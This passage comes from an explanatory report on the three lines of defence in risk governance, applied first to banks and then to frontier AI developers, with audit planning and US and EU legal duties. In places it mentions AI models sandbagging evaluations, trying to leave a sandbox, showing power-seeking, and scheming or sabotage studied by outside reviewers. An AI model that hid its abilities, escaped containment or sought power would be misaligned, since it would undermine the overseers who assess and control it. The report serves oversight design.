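Risk staff need information from the business, and the business can choose what to send. An employee at the insurer told Zhivitskaya that the one sure way for the model to fail is for the first line to keep "its files and mouths closed". The employee expected this where the head of a business unit had much more power than the corresponding head of risk, where the risk leaders didn't notice how selective their information was, or where the business saw no point in the requests and lacked the staff to answer them. Only the first of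 these causes is about power, and a busy team that thinks a request is pointless can leave the risk department without information it needs while meaning no harm.

Giving risk staff their own access to the records would help with all three. But the people who pass information upward have to leave most of it out, and they may leave out the wrong things. At the insurer, a small group drafted the board's risk report, which then went through weeks of internal review. The directors could not easily tell what earlier drafts had contained.

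Complete and honest reports can also mislead. Before the crisis, many banks reported little or no net exposure to risky American mortgages because they had taken out hedges, positions meant to gain when the original investment loses. According to Zhivitskaya, the hedges protected the banks only against modest falls in prices, since the banks had assumed that larger falls could not happen. The reports therefore gave directors a false sense of safety. If a trader, a risk analyst and an auditor all start from the same net figure, they will all miss this danger.

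### Whether the extra checks are worth the money

A non-executive director told Zhivitskaya that a bank could have someone from risk, compliance or audit shadow every step of every transaction. The director thought this would be fairly safe but expensive, and that the bank would probably not be a very nice place to work.

No bank goes that far, but some have spent a lot on additional controls. Another Risk.net article, *The three lines of defence*, reports that banks have had to revise the model almost constantly. Many put risk controllers inside the first line to make traders think more like risk managers, which was costly and left the first line top-heavy. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander are among the banks that changed their frameworks, either by adding intermediate lines or by assigning people to lines by what they do rather than by department. A senior risk manager at a large American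 bank, whose job is to make the model work, gave a personal estimate that the industry was about 80% of the way to a mature model, up from 30% three or four years before.

The £133 billion justifies the expense of risk managers only if they would have prevented the rescue, and the banks that needed rescuing already employed some. If they could prevent a single rescue on that scale, the savings would pay for a great many of them.

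### A fourth line of supervisors and outside auditors

Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line, made up of the supervisors who regulate banks and the external auditors who check their accounts. Both would stay outside the bank but have a recognized role in its controls and regularly exchange information with its internal auditors.

They argue that supervisors, external auditors and internal auditors each know things the others need. Supervisors often lack the staff and money to examine a bank's internal controls themselves, while external auditors may already have done so. Supervisors may know about breaches of regulation that affect the accounts. An internal auditor who struggles to get management to act could also benefit if a supervisor knew of the auditor's findings, although a bank might dislike this and tell its auditors less.

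The exchange of information could go wrong in several ways, some of which Arndorfer and Minto discuss. An auditor who works for several banks might reveal one bank's secrets to another. Some countries don't protect external auditors from lawsuits if they disclose confidential information to a supervisor. An auditor there may have to ask the bank's board and management for permission, or pass the warning through management, which would make it much less useful if management is the problem.

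Switzerland has long relied on a version of this cooperation, in which the regulator leaves on-site examinations of banks to licensed external auditors. Arndorfer and Minto report that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found significant weaknesses in the system. The IMF criticized having banks pay the auditors who examined them, and preferred paying auditors from a fund that the banks would finance and the regulator would run. This arrangement is similar to the central pool that paid pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

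A more basic objection is that outsiders performed poorly in the financial crisis. The Parliamentary Commission found that regulators had concentrated on detailed rules and procedures, an approach that "all but guaranteed that the big risks would be missed". According to Accountancy Age's *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting*, the commission also concluded that external auditors were too close to the banks and at best had failed to act as the last line of defense. Arndorfer and Minto also cite a 2014 survey by audit regulators, who had inspected audits of the most important financial institutions. In 27% of the inspected audits, they found shortcomings in how the auditors had tested internal controls. A shortcoming means that the auditor's work was not good enough to be sure the accounts were right, though they may have been.

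Schuett reports that Davies and Zhivitskaya thought more lines would make the model too complicated, and that neither firms nor regulators wanted structural changes. The second point is not evidence about what would work. The point about complexity is stronger, because a fourth group gives the other three someone else to rely on. A supervisor who has become part of a bank's controls might also be reluctant to condemn them.

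Most of the benefit seems to come from sharing information, which doesn't require a new line. The IIA's diagram already includes outside assurance providers without giving them a number. The Parliamentary Commission criticized both supervisors and external auditors, but recommended compulsory dialogue between them.

### Almost no evidence that the model works

Many banks use the three lines model, but little research has examined whether it makes them safer. Schuett looked for studies of its effect on risk and found none of high quality. Researchers have studied internal audit by itself, but it is only one of the three lines.

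The closest thing to a test of the model that Schuett found is a 2022 study by Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi of the 500 largest companies in Denmark. Companies that followed first- and second-line practices more closely tended to perform better financially, but the result doesn't cover the third line. The finding is mildly encouraging, though a company can be profitable because it takes large risks that have not yet gone wrong. Well-managed companies may also be both more profitable and more diligent about risk, without one causing the other.

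Researchers could compare banks whose chief risk officer reports to the board with banks where the officer reports to the chief executive. If the first group lost less money in a crisis, that would be useful evidence about reporting lines. However, the boards' caution might also explain the smaller losses, since cautious boards may be more likely to want the officer to report to them. The comparison would not test the whole model, because both groups would probably have all three lines. Researchers would need banks that don't use the model for that, and the surveys of auditors suggest that those are scarce.

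Schuett suggests other reasons for the lack of evidence. Companies apply the model in such different ways that they are hard to compare, and scholars may prefer to study profits because those are what most practitioners care about. He also considers randomized trials of organizational changes infeasible, which seems too pessimistic given the Gujarat experiment. A large bank could run a similar trial by having a random half of its branches report limit breaches straight to the board's risk committee. Disasters would be too rare to compare, so researchers would have to measure something more frequent, such as how quickly each branch corrected its breaches.

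Without such studies, most of the evidence about the model comes from scandals. This sample is biased because parliaments don't hold inquiries when the model works, for example, when a risk analyst persuades a trader to sell in time.

### A bad model or a badly run one

Many people in the industry blame the model's failures in banks on poor implementation. Oliver Wyman's *Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (2015) argues that firms adopted it half-heartedly and managed risk poorly as a result. This claim calls for some caution because Oliver Wyman is a consultancy, and consultancies can earn money by helping banks implement the model properly. FMSB, the standards body that warned against in-between roles such as "1.5", observed in 2023 that problems had kept occurring and that people had periodically seen the model as badly designed, badly implemented or both. Schuett treats past failures as weak evidence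 against the model, because poor implementation could also explain them. He is equally cautious about treating its popularity as evidence that it works, because companies may keep using it out of habit.

The details of the two cases mostly support the model's defenders. Control staff at Société Générale were supposed to challenge the trader's explanations but did not do so forcefully. Auditors at UBS were supposed to report to the board but did not finish in time. Neither case suggests that the bank would have been safer without control staff or auditors.

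But the model is partly to blame. A bank could fill every role in the IIA's 2020 text and still pay its traders only for revenue and its risk staff much less. The text assigns responsibilities but barely covers whether the people who hold them will have the standing to carry them out. If the same imbalance of pay and status undermines the model in one bank after another, a board should treat that as a predictable weakness of the model. The Parliamentary Commission took roughly this view. It wanted to keep the lines separate but add personal responsibility, protection from dismissal and closer scrutiny by regulators.

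This defense also means that no failure can count against the model if people judge a bank's implementation to be bad only after the bank has failed. The model's vagueness makes it easier to blame the implementation. Zhivitskaya compared diagrams by the four largest accounting firms and found that they all made internal audit the third line but disagreed about where to put human resources. In 2010, the consultancy McKinsey used the same name for a division between individuals, business units and the bank's whole portfolio.

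The claim becomes testable if someone defines good implementation in advance. The Dutch central bank, which Rhizome quotes, suggests that a board look at how much of the second line's advice the bank adopts, and whether the first line acts on what the auditors find. A researcher could score a few dozen banks on such measures, wait for the next period of large losses, and see which banks lost the most. If the high-scoring banks did no better than the rest, the model's defenders could no longer blame poor implementation.

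The scores would need to be treated with some care, because a risk department could raise the share of its advice that traders adopt by recommending only what they already intended to do.

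## Assigning the three lines inside an AI developer

Banks already had traders, risk departments and auditors when they adopted the three lines model, but AI developers have research leads, alignment researchers, evaluators and policy staff, and it isn't obvious which line each belongs in. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, seems to have made the first detailed proposal in 2022, and published a revised version in 2023. The proposal was meant for research labs, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and large technology companies, such as Microsoft and Meta.

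| Line | At a research lab | At a large technology company |
|---|---|---|
| First: builds models and manages their risks | Research leads, up to an executive such as the chief scientific officer | Product managers, up to an executive such as the chief technology officer |
| Second: supports, monitors and challenges | A new risk team, or people in other teams who take on the job; legal and compliance staff | The existing risk team, with a wider job; legal and compliance staff |
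| Third: gives the board independent assurance | A new internal audit team, or at least one person | AI specialists within the existing internal audit team |

### Research and product leads own the risk

Under the proposal, a research lead in charge of a new model would have to identify how the model could cause harm, using lists of known risks, records of past incidents and imagined scenarios. The lead would then estimate how likely and how bad each harm is, partly from tests for dangerous abilities, and reduce the risk by training the model further or restricting access to it. The first line would also have to keep the company within the law and tell the board how much risk remains. Schuett expects the first line to need help with most of these tasks.

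Several managers may contribute to the same risk. A model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon depends on the training data, on the later training that teaches it to refuse, and on the tools that a product team connects to it. Schuett proposes a chain of responsibility that ends with an executive. He advises against splitting it between two executives because each would then feel less responsible. But a company with separate heads of research and product can hardly avoid a split unless it makes one of them responsible for risks that the other helps create.

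### Risk, legal and compliance staff challenge them

Second-line staff would draft policies and templates, train researchers, and advise on specialized problems. They would also monitor how well the first line manages risk. Schuett suggests they track figures such as the number of risks identified, the number of incidents, and the share of staff with the right training. These are weak measures on their own. For example, recorded incidents also fall when people stop reporting them.

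A chief risk officer would be accountable for the risk management process and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Lawyers could be in the first or second line. A lawyer responsible for making sure a release is legal is in the first line, while one who only writes an opinion on whether it is legal is in the second.

Many AI companies also have technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams that could do second-line work. Schuett thinks companies should "arguably avoid" giving them this work. His only stated reason is that these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A company could presumably change that by telling them that they are, and he suggests workshops for this purpose.

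A better reason supports part of the advice. If a technical safety team trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also belongs to the second line, it has to challenge its own work. But this problem doesn't arise for an ethics team that builds nothing, or for safety researchers who only test models.

Keeping every technical safety team out of the second line would probably do harm. To challenge a research lead about a model's abilities in biology, the second line needs people who can draw out those abilities, and many of them work on safety teams. Risk staff without that skill might have to accept the research lead's explanations, much as control staff at Société Générale accepted Kerviel's. Schuett lists evaluating dangerous capabilities as expertise that the second line can supply. He also names OpenAI's Preparedness team, which did this kind of technical work, as a rare example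 of a risk management team at a lab.

The advice is more convincing as a warning against adding risk oversight to a busy team's existing duties. A developer could instead move some evaluators into a team whose main job is to challenge the builders and leave the people who train the model where they are.

### Internal audit reports to the board

Internal auditors would examine the work of the first two lines, for example by interviewing research leads, attending development meetings and looking for flaws in the company's safety framework. They could also bring in a red team to look for risks those lines had missed. Schuett wants them to check how well the company has implemented the three lines model, too.

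Schuett thinks an ethics board could take on some third-line work if it is independent of management. Auditors in a developer's internal audit unit would need to know something about AI, but he describes the profession of AI-specific internal auditor as still at an early stage.

### Three arguments from plausibility

Schuett makes three arguments for the three lines model. Good studies are lacking, so he describes his case as theoretical and often reliant on "abstract plausibility considerations".

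One argument for the three lines model is that it would help companies find and close gaps in coverage. For example, evaluators may assume that the security team is watching for an AI model that tries to leave its sandbox, while the security team assumes that the evaluators are. A company that writes down who is responsible for each risk is more likely to notice such a gap, and its auditors can look for others.

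The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes several classed as moderate or severe. Schuett finds it plausible that such gaps caused some of them, and offers this in reply to the possible objection that the gaps are rare or concern only minor risks. He admits that this is speculative because there is no public data on the causes.

Another objection is that capable, willing people matter more than any scheme. Schuett answers that both are necessary. That is too strong, because two competent managers could discover the sandbox problem just by talking to each other. He needs only the weaker claim that some gaps would go unnoticed without a scheme, which is easy to believe in a company with thousands of employees.

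Schuett's second argument is that auditors would find risk management practices that look good on paper but don't work. A company might rely on a single, incomplete list of risks, or fail to consider that someone could deliberately get around a safeguard. Its risk managers might also worry most about the dangers that come most easily to mind.

Companies could object that they are already careful when the stakes are high. Schuett accepts that this is true in obvious cases but wouldn't rely on it in others, and notes that Anthropic has described its own difficulties in evaluating models. The later Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that OpenAI had left unmonitored, supports his view.

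Some companies might say they already have people who do the equivalent of internal audit. As far as Schuett knows, those people are not independent of management, and their main responsibility is not checking whether risk management works. He considers this second argument one of the best for the model, though it depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to do the job.

Schuett also argues that internal auditors would keep the board better informed. Directors can replace the chief executive or block a partnership, but they rely on executives to tell them when such action is needed. Internal auditors would give them an ally inside the company. Outside auditors could also inform the board, but he says they may lack context, may not get to see sensitive research, and usually examine a company only at a single point in time. He wants companies to use both internal and outside auditors.

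Critics in other industries complain that internal auditors intervene too late and team up with the managers they should monitor. Schuett takes this criticism seriously but blames the people in audit units and the way companies set those units up. Bankers defend the three lines model in the same way, and his argument is as hard to test as theirs.

The arguments about risk management practices and board oversight depend mainly on internal audit, and the argument about gaps in risk coverage depends partly on it. A developer that found all three convincing could create an audit unit and leave its evaluators under the head of research. The case for a separate second line rests more on how the people who build a model benefit from releasing it. In the 2022 version of his paper, Schuett cautioned that the three lines model's effects "should not be overstated" and asked other researchers to test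 his claims.

### Teams that are hard to place

What a team does when a model turns out to be dangerous shows which line it belongs to better than its name does, because the three lines are roles.

Alignment researchers who train the model are first line because they choose what the training rewards and are responsible for the resulting model, including fixing its problems. This is true even if they care more about safety than anyone else in the company. Schuett's sample organization chart places the head of alignment beside the research teams. If these researchers also write the report on whether the model is well behaved, somebody in the second line should repeat their most important tests. Alignment researchers who take no part in training and only look for hidden goals in other people's models are effectively evaluators.

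Dangerous-capability evaluators can belong to any of the lines. Schuett mentions their work under both the first and the second. This may look inconsistent, but the same biological test can serve different purposes:

- A research team runs it halfway through training to decide what to change. This is first-line work.
- Evaluators under the chief risk officer run it before release to check the research team's claim that the model is safe. This is second-line work.
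- Internal auditors hire experts to run it because they want to know what the others missed. This is third-line work.

A small developer may have only one evaluation team, which helps the builders during training and judges the model before release. The Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 text allows companies to blend the first two lines in this way. The risk is that evaluators will judge safeguards they suggested themselves. The company could reduce this risk by having team members who didn't help the builders run the release tests.

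METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, calls a review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team an "internal audit". That is accurate in the everyday sense, since people inside the company examined their colleagues' work. But in the three lines model, internal audit is independent of management, so a stress-testing team that lacks this independence is closer to the second line.

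A safety committee that advises on releases, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, also does second-line work. But if the head of product sits on the committee, a first-line leader is helping to challenge their own release. The committee can't give the board independent assurance about releases it helped decide, whether or not it has a veto. A committee of directors, however, belongs to the governing body and not to any of the three lines.

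### A disputed test before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Under its safety framework, ordinary safeguards are enough if the model raises novices' success rate at planning a dangerous biological procedure by less than 20 percentage points. The research team tests 40 novices. Six of the 20 who have only the internet succeed (30%), compared with nine of the 20 who also have the model (45%). The difference is 15 points, so the research lead proposes to release the model on schedule.

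The chief risk officer's evaluators repeat the test with new novices, but first teach those who have the model how to ask it questions. This time 12 of the 20 with the model succeed (60%), compared with six of the 20 without it (30%). The difference is now 30 points, well above the threshold.

The research lead objects that real novices would not get a lesson. The evaluators reply that the same advice will be online within a week of the release. Both have a point. The groups are also too small to settle the matter, because with 20 people in each, the difference between 9 and 12 successes could easily be luck.

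The research lead owns the risk and could resolve the dispute by adding stronger safeguards or waiting for a larger test, but wants to keep the date. The chief risk officer recommends treating the threshold as crossed until the company has tested 200 novices, which would take a month. A lawyer for the company points out that it promised in its framework to use the best available methods for drawing out a model's abilities, so ignoring the higher result might break that promise.

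The safety committee hears both sides. One of its members is the head of product, who has already promised the model to customers. The committee recommends releasing on time with an extra classifier for biology questions and running the larger test afterwards. The chief risk officer disagrees in writing. The chief executive follows the committee's advice and accepts the remaining risk.

In the briefing for the board, the chief executive describes the results as "close to the threshold", which is too favorable a description given the figures of 15 and 30. Because the chief risk officer also reports to the board's risk committee, the directors see both numbers and the written objection. They can ask why the company won't wait a month, and they can reverse the decision.

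The internal auditors, who took no part in the decision, check some months later whether both teams tested the same version of the model, whether both results reached the committee, and whether the classifier was on when customers first got access. They also find four similar disputes in earlier releases, all of which the company settled in favor of the lower result. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they suggest that the second line's objections make no difference. The auditors also report that the framework has no rule for conflicting results, and leave it to management to write one.

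The second result might have stayed in a draft if the evaluators had worked for the research lead, and the directors might have heard only "close to the threshold" if the chief risk officer had reported only to the chief executive. Reporting lines can't show whether 15 or 30 is closer to the truth. At best, they bring the disagreement to someone who can order the larger test and delay the release until the results are in.

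### Legal duties in the EU, California and New York

In 2022, Schuett listed as an open question whether regulators might one day require AI companies to use the three lines model. None of the three main texts on internal governance requires it outright, though the European one comes close.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must the company assign duties? | Must the checkers be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
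| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Yes, four kinds of duty | Only if the company takes an optional route to compliance |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | It must describe its governance practices | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | It must describe its governance practices in detail | No |

The EU text comes from a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Commitment 8 is in the code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced of these models. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Other companies must still obey the Act, but have to show that they do in some other way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voiced support for the code in July 2025, while Meta refused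 to sign.

Under Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must "clearly define responsibilities" for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance. These responsibilities closely match the roles of the board and the three lines. Companies may divide them to suit their structure, and they need to involve internal audit only "if available".

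The stricter rules are in an optional route to compliance. Regulators will presume that a company has defined responsibilities properly if, as far as its risks call for it, the company does all of the following:

- It assigns oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- It makes the executives who run activities such as research and product development responsible for managing the risks.
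- It gives support and monitoring, including risk assessments, to an executive who "must not also be responsible" for research or product development.
- It assigns assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or its equivalent in support.

The "must not" applies only to companies that take this route, and small and medium-sized companies get easier terms. It is also fairly narrow, because the two executives can report to the same chief executive, who may want the release and may set their pay. The route is stricter than Schuett's proposal in one respect, because it puts risk assessments under the separate executive, while Schuett has the first line estimate its own risks.

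Commitment 8 sets weaker requirements for other parts of organizational independence. The company's leadership must oversee whether people with risk duties get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. But "sufficient independence" for those who assess risks appears only in a list of possible signs of a healthy risk culture. The company must describe in its safety framework how it has divided the duties. The public may never see this description because, according to CSET, companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks only under limited conditions.

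Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on September 29, 2025, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure it carries out the rest. It must also cover how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The code section doesn't specify who should do this work, so a company could apparently comply while its head of research supervised all of it.

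Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that California bars retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents who report substantial dangers to the authorities. This makes it safer for an evaluator to speak up, but it doesn't change whom the evaluator works for.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The internal governance clause in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) has the same wording as California's. The main difference is that New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. On November 17, 2026, the state's attorney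 general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

New York can still enforce a company's voluntary promise of independence. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. If a framework promises that the chief risk officer reports to the board, the company must change the framework to move that officer under the head of research, and publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The lawyer in the release example would have a similar reason to worry about the promise to use the best available methods.

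The penalties also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes only that "senior staff review safety results" makes a promise that is hard to break, but New York's requirement for detail may make such a vague statement risky there. Illinois has gone further than either state. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer's compliance and internal controls every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

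## Internal audit and outside assurance for frontier AI developers

An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, while an auditor assesses whether the company's way of learning that and responding to it is trustworthy.

Suppose evaluators report that a new model can't break into a well-protected computer network. An auditor would check how long they let the model try, whether they tested the version customers will get, and whether the people who approved the release saw the result. The auditor would also ask what the company would have done if the model had succeeded. The company can fail this audit even if the model is harmless, because the evaluators may have stopped after ten minutes and reached the right conclusion by luck. A company with a dangerous model can still pass, as long as it found the danger and restricted access to the model.

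Schuett similarly distinguishes between two people who report to the board. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can rely on the chief risk officer's reports.

### Schuett's case for internal auditors

Part of Schuett's case for an internal audit function is the one he makes for the three lines model as a whole, that auditors notice bad practices and tell the board about them. He goes into more detail about evaluations, which he thinks can mislead a company in four ways:

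- The company may never test for a certain ability. Auditors could ask how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for.
- Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Auditors could take an early set of results and see how well they predict later ones.
- The people who build a model often run the tests during training, and they have reasons to play down a bad result. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge convenient interpretations.
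- Most tests look only at behavior, so a model that recognized a test could hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for this themselves.

Comparing one developer's list of tests with another's takes little technical skill and would probably catch the most obvious omissions, but not a danger the whole industry has overlooked. Detecting sandbagging is a research problem, and a few auditors are unlikely to make much progress on it.

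Auditors could also check whether staff follow the company's safety framework. The frameworks that Schuett examined commit developers to pause if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough. They may meet the framework's literal requirements but ignore its purpose. Auditors would be more likely to notice this if they attended meetings and interviewed staff instead of only reading documents.

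Schuett also argues that auditors could protect whistleblowers. He imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. The engineer could go to internal audit, which doesn't answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company. Schuett admits that this isn't a typical job for auditors. The arrangement also depends on the engineer trusting the auditors to keep a secret from the executives they meet every week.

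### Friction, capture and skill

Internal audits can delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Fixing them and repeating the assessment could have added weeks or months.

He replies that the delay would have been good for society and perhaps for the company. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, wiping out about $100 billion in market value, after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But customers notice mistakes like Bard's, so the example gives a company a reason to check that its chatbot gets facts right, and much less reason to check whether it would help a novice make a weapon.

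Executives can also capture internal auditors. The auditors formally answer to the board, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. In Schuett's view, every audit unit constantly struggles to stay independent.

How well the internal audit unit works also depends on the skills of its staff. Schuett thinks few candidates know both auditing and AI, and suggests that developers hire some auditors and train them in AI, and some AI governance experts and train them in auditing.

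The shortage of skilled people makes capture more likely. Many of the people who can judge a cyber evaluation already work at frontier developers, and some who moved into internal audit would expect to return to research. In the experiment with 79 internal auditors described earlier, reporting lines affected the judgment only of those who saw audit as a stepping stone into management. Former evaluators would also normally have to wait 12 months before auditing their old work. By then, a company that releases a model every four months will have released three more, and the evaluators' knowledge will be going out of date.

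### What studies of internal audit have found

Researchers have often studied internal audit in ordinary companies, and the literature Schuett reviews associates it with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. One study also found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security.

In the study closest to this question, Carcello and colleagues (2020) compared business units that internal auditors had examined with units they had not, and linked the audits to a decline in perceived risk. This is encouraging, but it does not show that actual risk fell, since managers may feel safer just because the audit is over. Auditors also tend to pick the units that look riskiest, which have the most room to improve even without an audit. Comparing similar units would reduce this selection problem but could not remove it entirely.

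Most of the other findings are associations too, so good management may explain both why companies have auditors and why they are profitable. None of these studies can show whether auditors would prevent a rare disaster, because most of the companies studied didn't experience one. A large developer could get better evidence by auditing a random half of its teams first and then paying outsiders to look for flaws in both halves.

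### What to audit

A developer that decides to have internal auditors must choose what they examine, who they are, how often they look and what they may see. Gomez and colleagues work through the options for each choice. They divide the possible subjects into three levels:

| Level | Example of a question for the auditors | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
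| The model | Do the classifiers still block harmful answers when someone tries to get around them? | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Would staff notice someone copying an unreleased model? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the people who approved the release know the test results? | Slowest | Low |

The findings of a model audit go out of date quickly because attackers keep finding new methods and the company keeps changing the model. The audit can also delay a release. Governance audits consist mainly of interviews and reading documents, and their findings stay current longer because decision-making authority rarely changes.

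A developer that chose audits by price would therefore audit only its governance. Gomez and colleagues use the credit bureau Equifax to show why that is risky. Equifax's documented risk registers and incident procedures might have satisfied an auditor who read only the documents. But the company failed to patch known security flaws, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

A new internal audit unit should probably start with the systems surrounding the model. Auditors in other industries already know how to check access controls, logs and incident response, so the unit would need fewer AI specialists. These auditors can find out whether staff would notice a successful attack on the model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed.

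### Who should do it

The auditors can be employees, an outside firm, or a mixture of the two. Employees know the company and can review sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A hired firm can start quickly and brings experience from other clients. However, it would need access to some of the developer's most dangerous secrets, and if it also sells the developer consulting, it has a financial reason to avoid criticizing the developer.

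Companies can change who does their internal audit. The British bank Monzo fully outsourced the work in 2018, later shared it between its own staff and outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favor a permanent head of internal audit on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The head can keep the most sensitive evidence inside the company and let the specialists work from verified answers. This protects secrets, but it makes the specialists depend on what the company tells them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. METR rightly stated where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. A board that doesn't read that assessment will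 rely on the review more than it should.

### How often, and with what access

Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Reconsidering the audit plan itself takes far fewer resources, mainly the head of audit's time. Professional standards require the underlying risk assessment at least once a year, and guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter.

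An annual audit plan can become outdated within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. In November, it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI had done most of the work. An auditor who had ranked the company's risks in July would have had good reason to rank them again by November.

Between annual audits, a company can order a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives narrower assurance. It can also automate some checks to run continuously. Automated checks suit records such as access logs and spare engineers many document requests, but someone still has to check that the tool works correctly.

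Under professional standards, internal auditors should see everything they need. At an AI developer, this creates a security risk, because each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to get them. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four kinds. Organization charts and board minutes are fairly harmless and show what the company intends. Written procedures show how it plans to carry that out. Interviews and incident records show what staff actually do. Logs, evaluation results and the model itself are the most sensitive, and show whether the technical safeguards work.

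An auditor who can't see the last two kinds can confirm that a good procedure exists but not that anyone follows it. The profession calls this weaker conclusion "limited assurance", as opposed to "reasonable assurance", which rests on sufficient evidence. An auditor without access should give only limited assurance and explain why.

A developer can give outsiders access without handing over the model. Technical auditors can work in a clean room, a closed computing environment from which they can't copy anything. The developer can also limit how long outsiders have access and how many queries they make. OpenAI set such limits in 2025 when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, examine the hidden reasoning of two of its models for signs of scheming.

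### A plan for a release every 110 days

Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major releases. Suppose a developer releases models at that pace, on January 15, May 5, August 23 and December 11. It has a head of internal audit and three auditors. The auditors each have 160 working days a year for audits, or 480 in total. The days for the three largest audits below come from a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, and the rest of the example is invented.

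| When | What the auditors examine | Auditor days |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | How evaluators test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 100 |
| May and June | Whether the classifiers block harmful answers | 100 |
| August and September | Whether staff can contain an incident | 80 |
| October | How leaders decided on the year's releases so far | 40 |
| At each of the four releases | Whether the released model is the one evaluators tested, with its safeguards on | 40 |
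| Held in reserve | Two rapid reviews | 120 |

The auditors can't do all of this for every model. The three largest audits take 280 days of work, or almost 19 weeks for three people, and the next model would be out before they finished. They therefore examine the company's methods, which carry over from one model to the next, and do only a short check at each release.

Each large audit starts just after a release, when the staff have more time to answer questions. The cyber audit takes about seven weeks and ends in early March. Suppose the auditors find that evaluators gave the model one hour per task, although a real attacker would let it run for days. The evaluators then have about two months to change the test before the May release, and the auditors can use part of their short check in May to see whether they did.

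The plan's weakness is the long gap before the auditors return to the cyber tests the next January. By then the company will have released three more models, perhaps after changing its methods again. If the evaluators replace their tests in July, the head of audit can use the reserve for a rapid review, which will take up to half the time between two of the company's releases. At a developer that released a model every 55 days, even a rapid review might not be finished before the next release.

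Some important audit findings will sound dull. In an example by Gomez and colleagues, auditors discover that the company deleted records of an incident under its normal data retention rules before anyone could investigate. They rate this as a medium risk, but a company that can't find out how someone misused its model has little chance of stopping the same misuse from happening again.

The plan doesn't specify what happens if management ignores a serious finding and wants to release anyway. Giving the auditors a veto would somewhat reduce their independence, but the board could adopt a rule that delays the next release until management has either fixed the problem or persuaded the directors that the fix can wait.

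### Which developers have internal auditors

In 2024, Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, although two years earlier he had observed that the big technology companies all seemed to have one. The likely explanation is that the audit units at companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, deal mainly with finance and ordinary computer systems and don't examine how the company's AI laboratory tests its models.

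Going public gives an AI developer a good reason to hire internal auditors, but mostly to review its accounts. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function that assesses risk management and internal controls. The rule is broad enough to cover AI risk but doesn't mention it specifically. Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Microsoft trade, proposed a similar requirement in 2013 but withdrew it. American public companies must also report on their controls over financial reporting, and many use internal auditors to help.

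Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The independence of its internal auditors, if it has or hires any, will depend largely on whom they report to. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, chairs its board, and the chief executive is also a member, so the full board includes people whose work the auditors would examine. It would be better for the auditors to report to a committee of directors who aren't executives. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, which helps, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

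Investors and regulators would learn more by asking a developer whether this year's board-approved audit plan includes the tests for dangerous abilities. They can learn little from the mere fact that the developer has an internal audit unit.

### Outside reviewers

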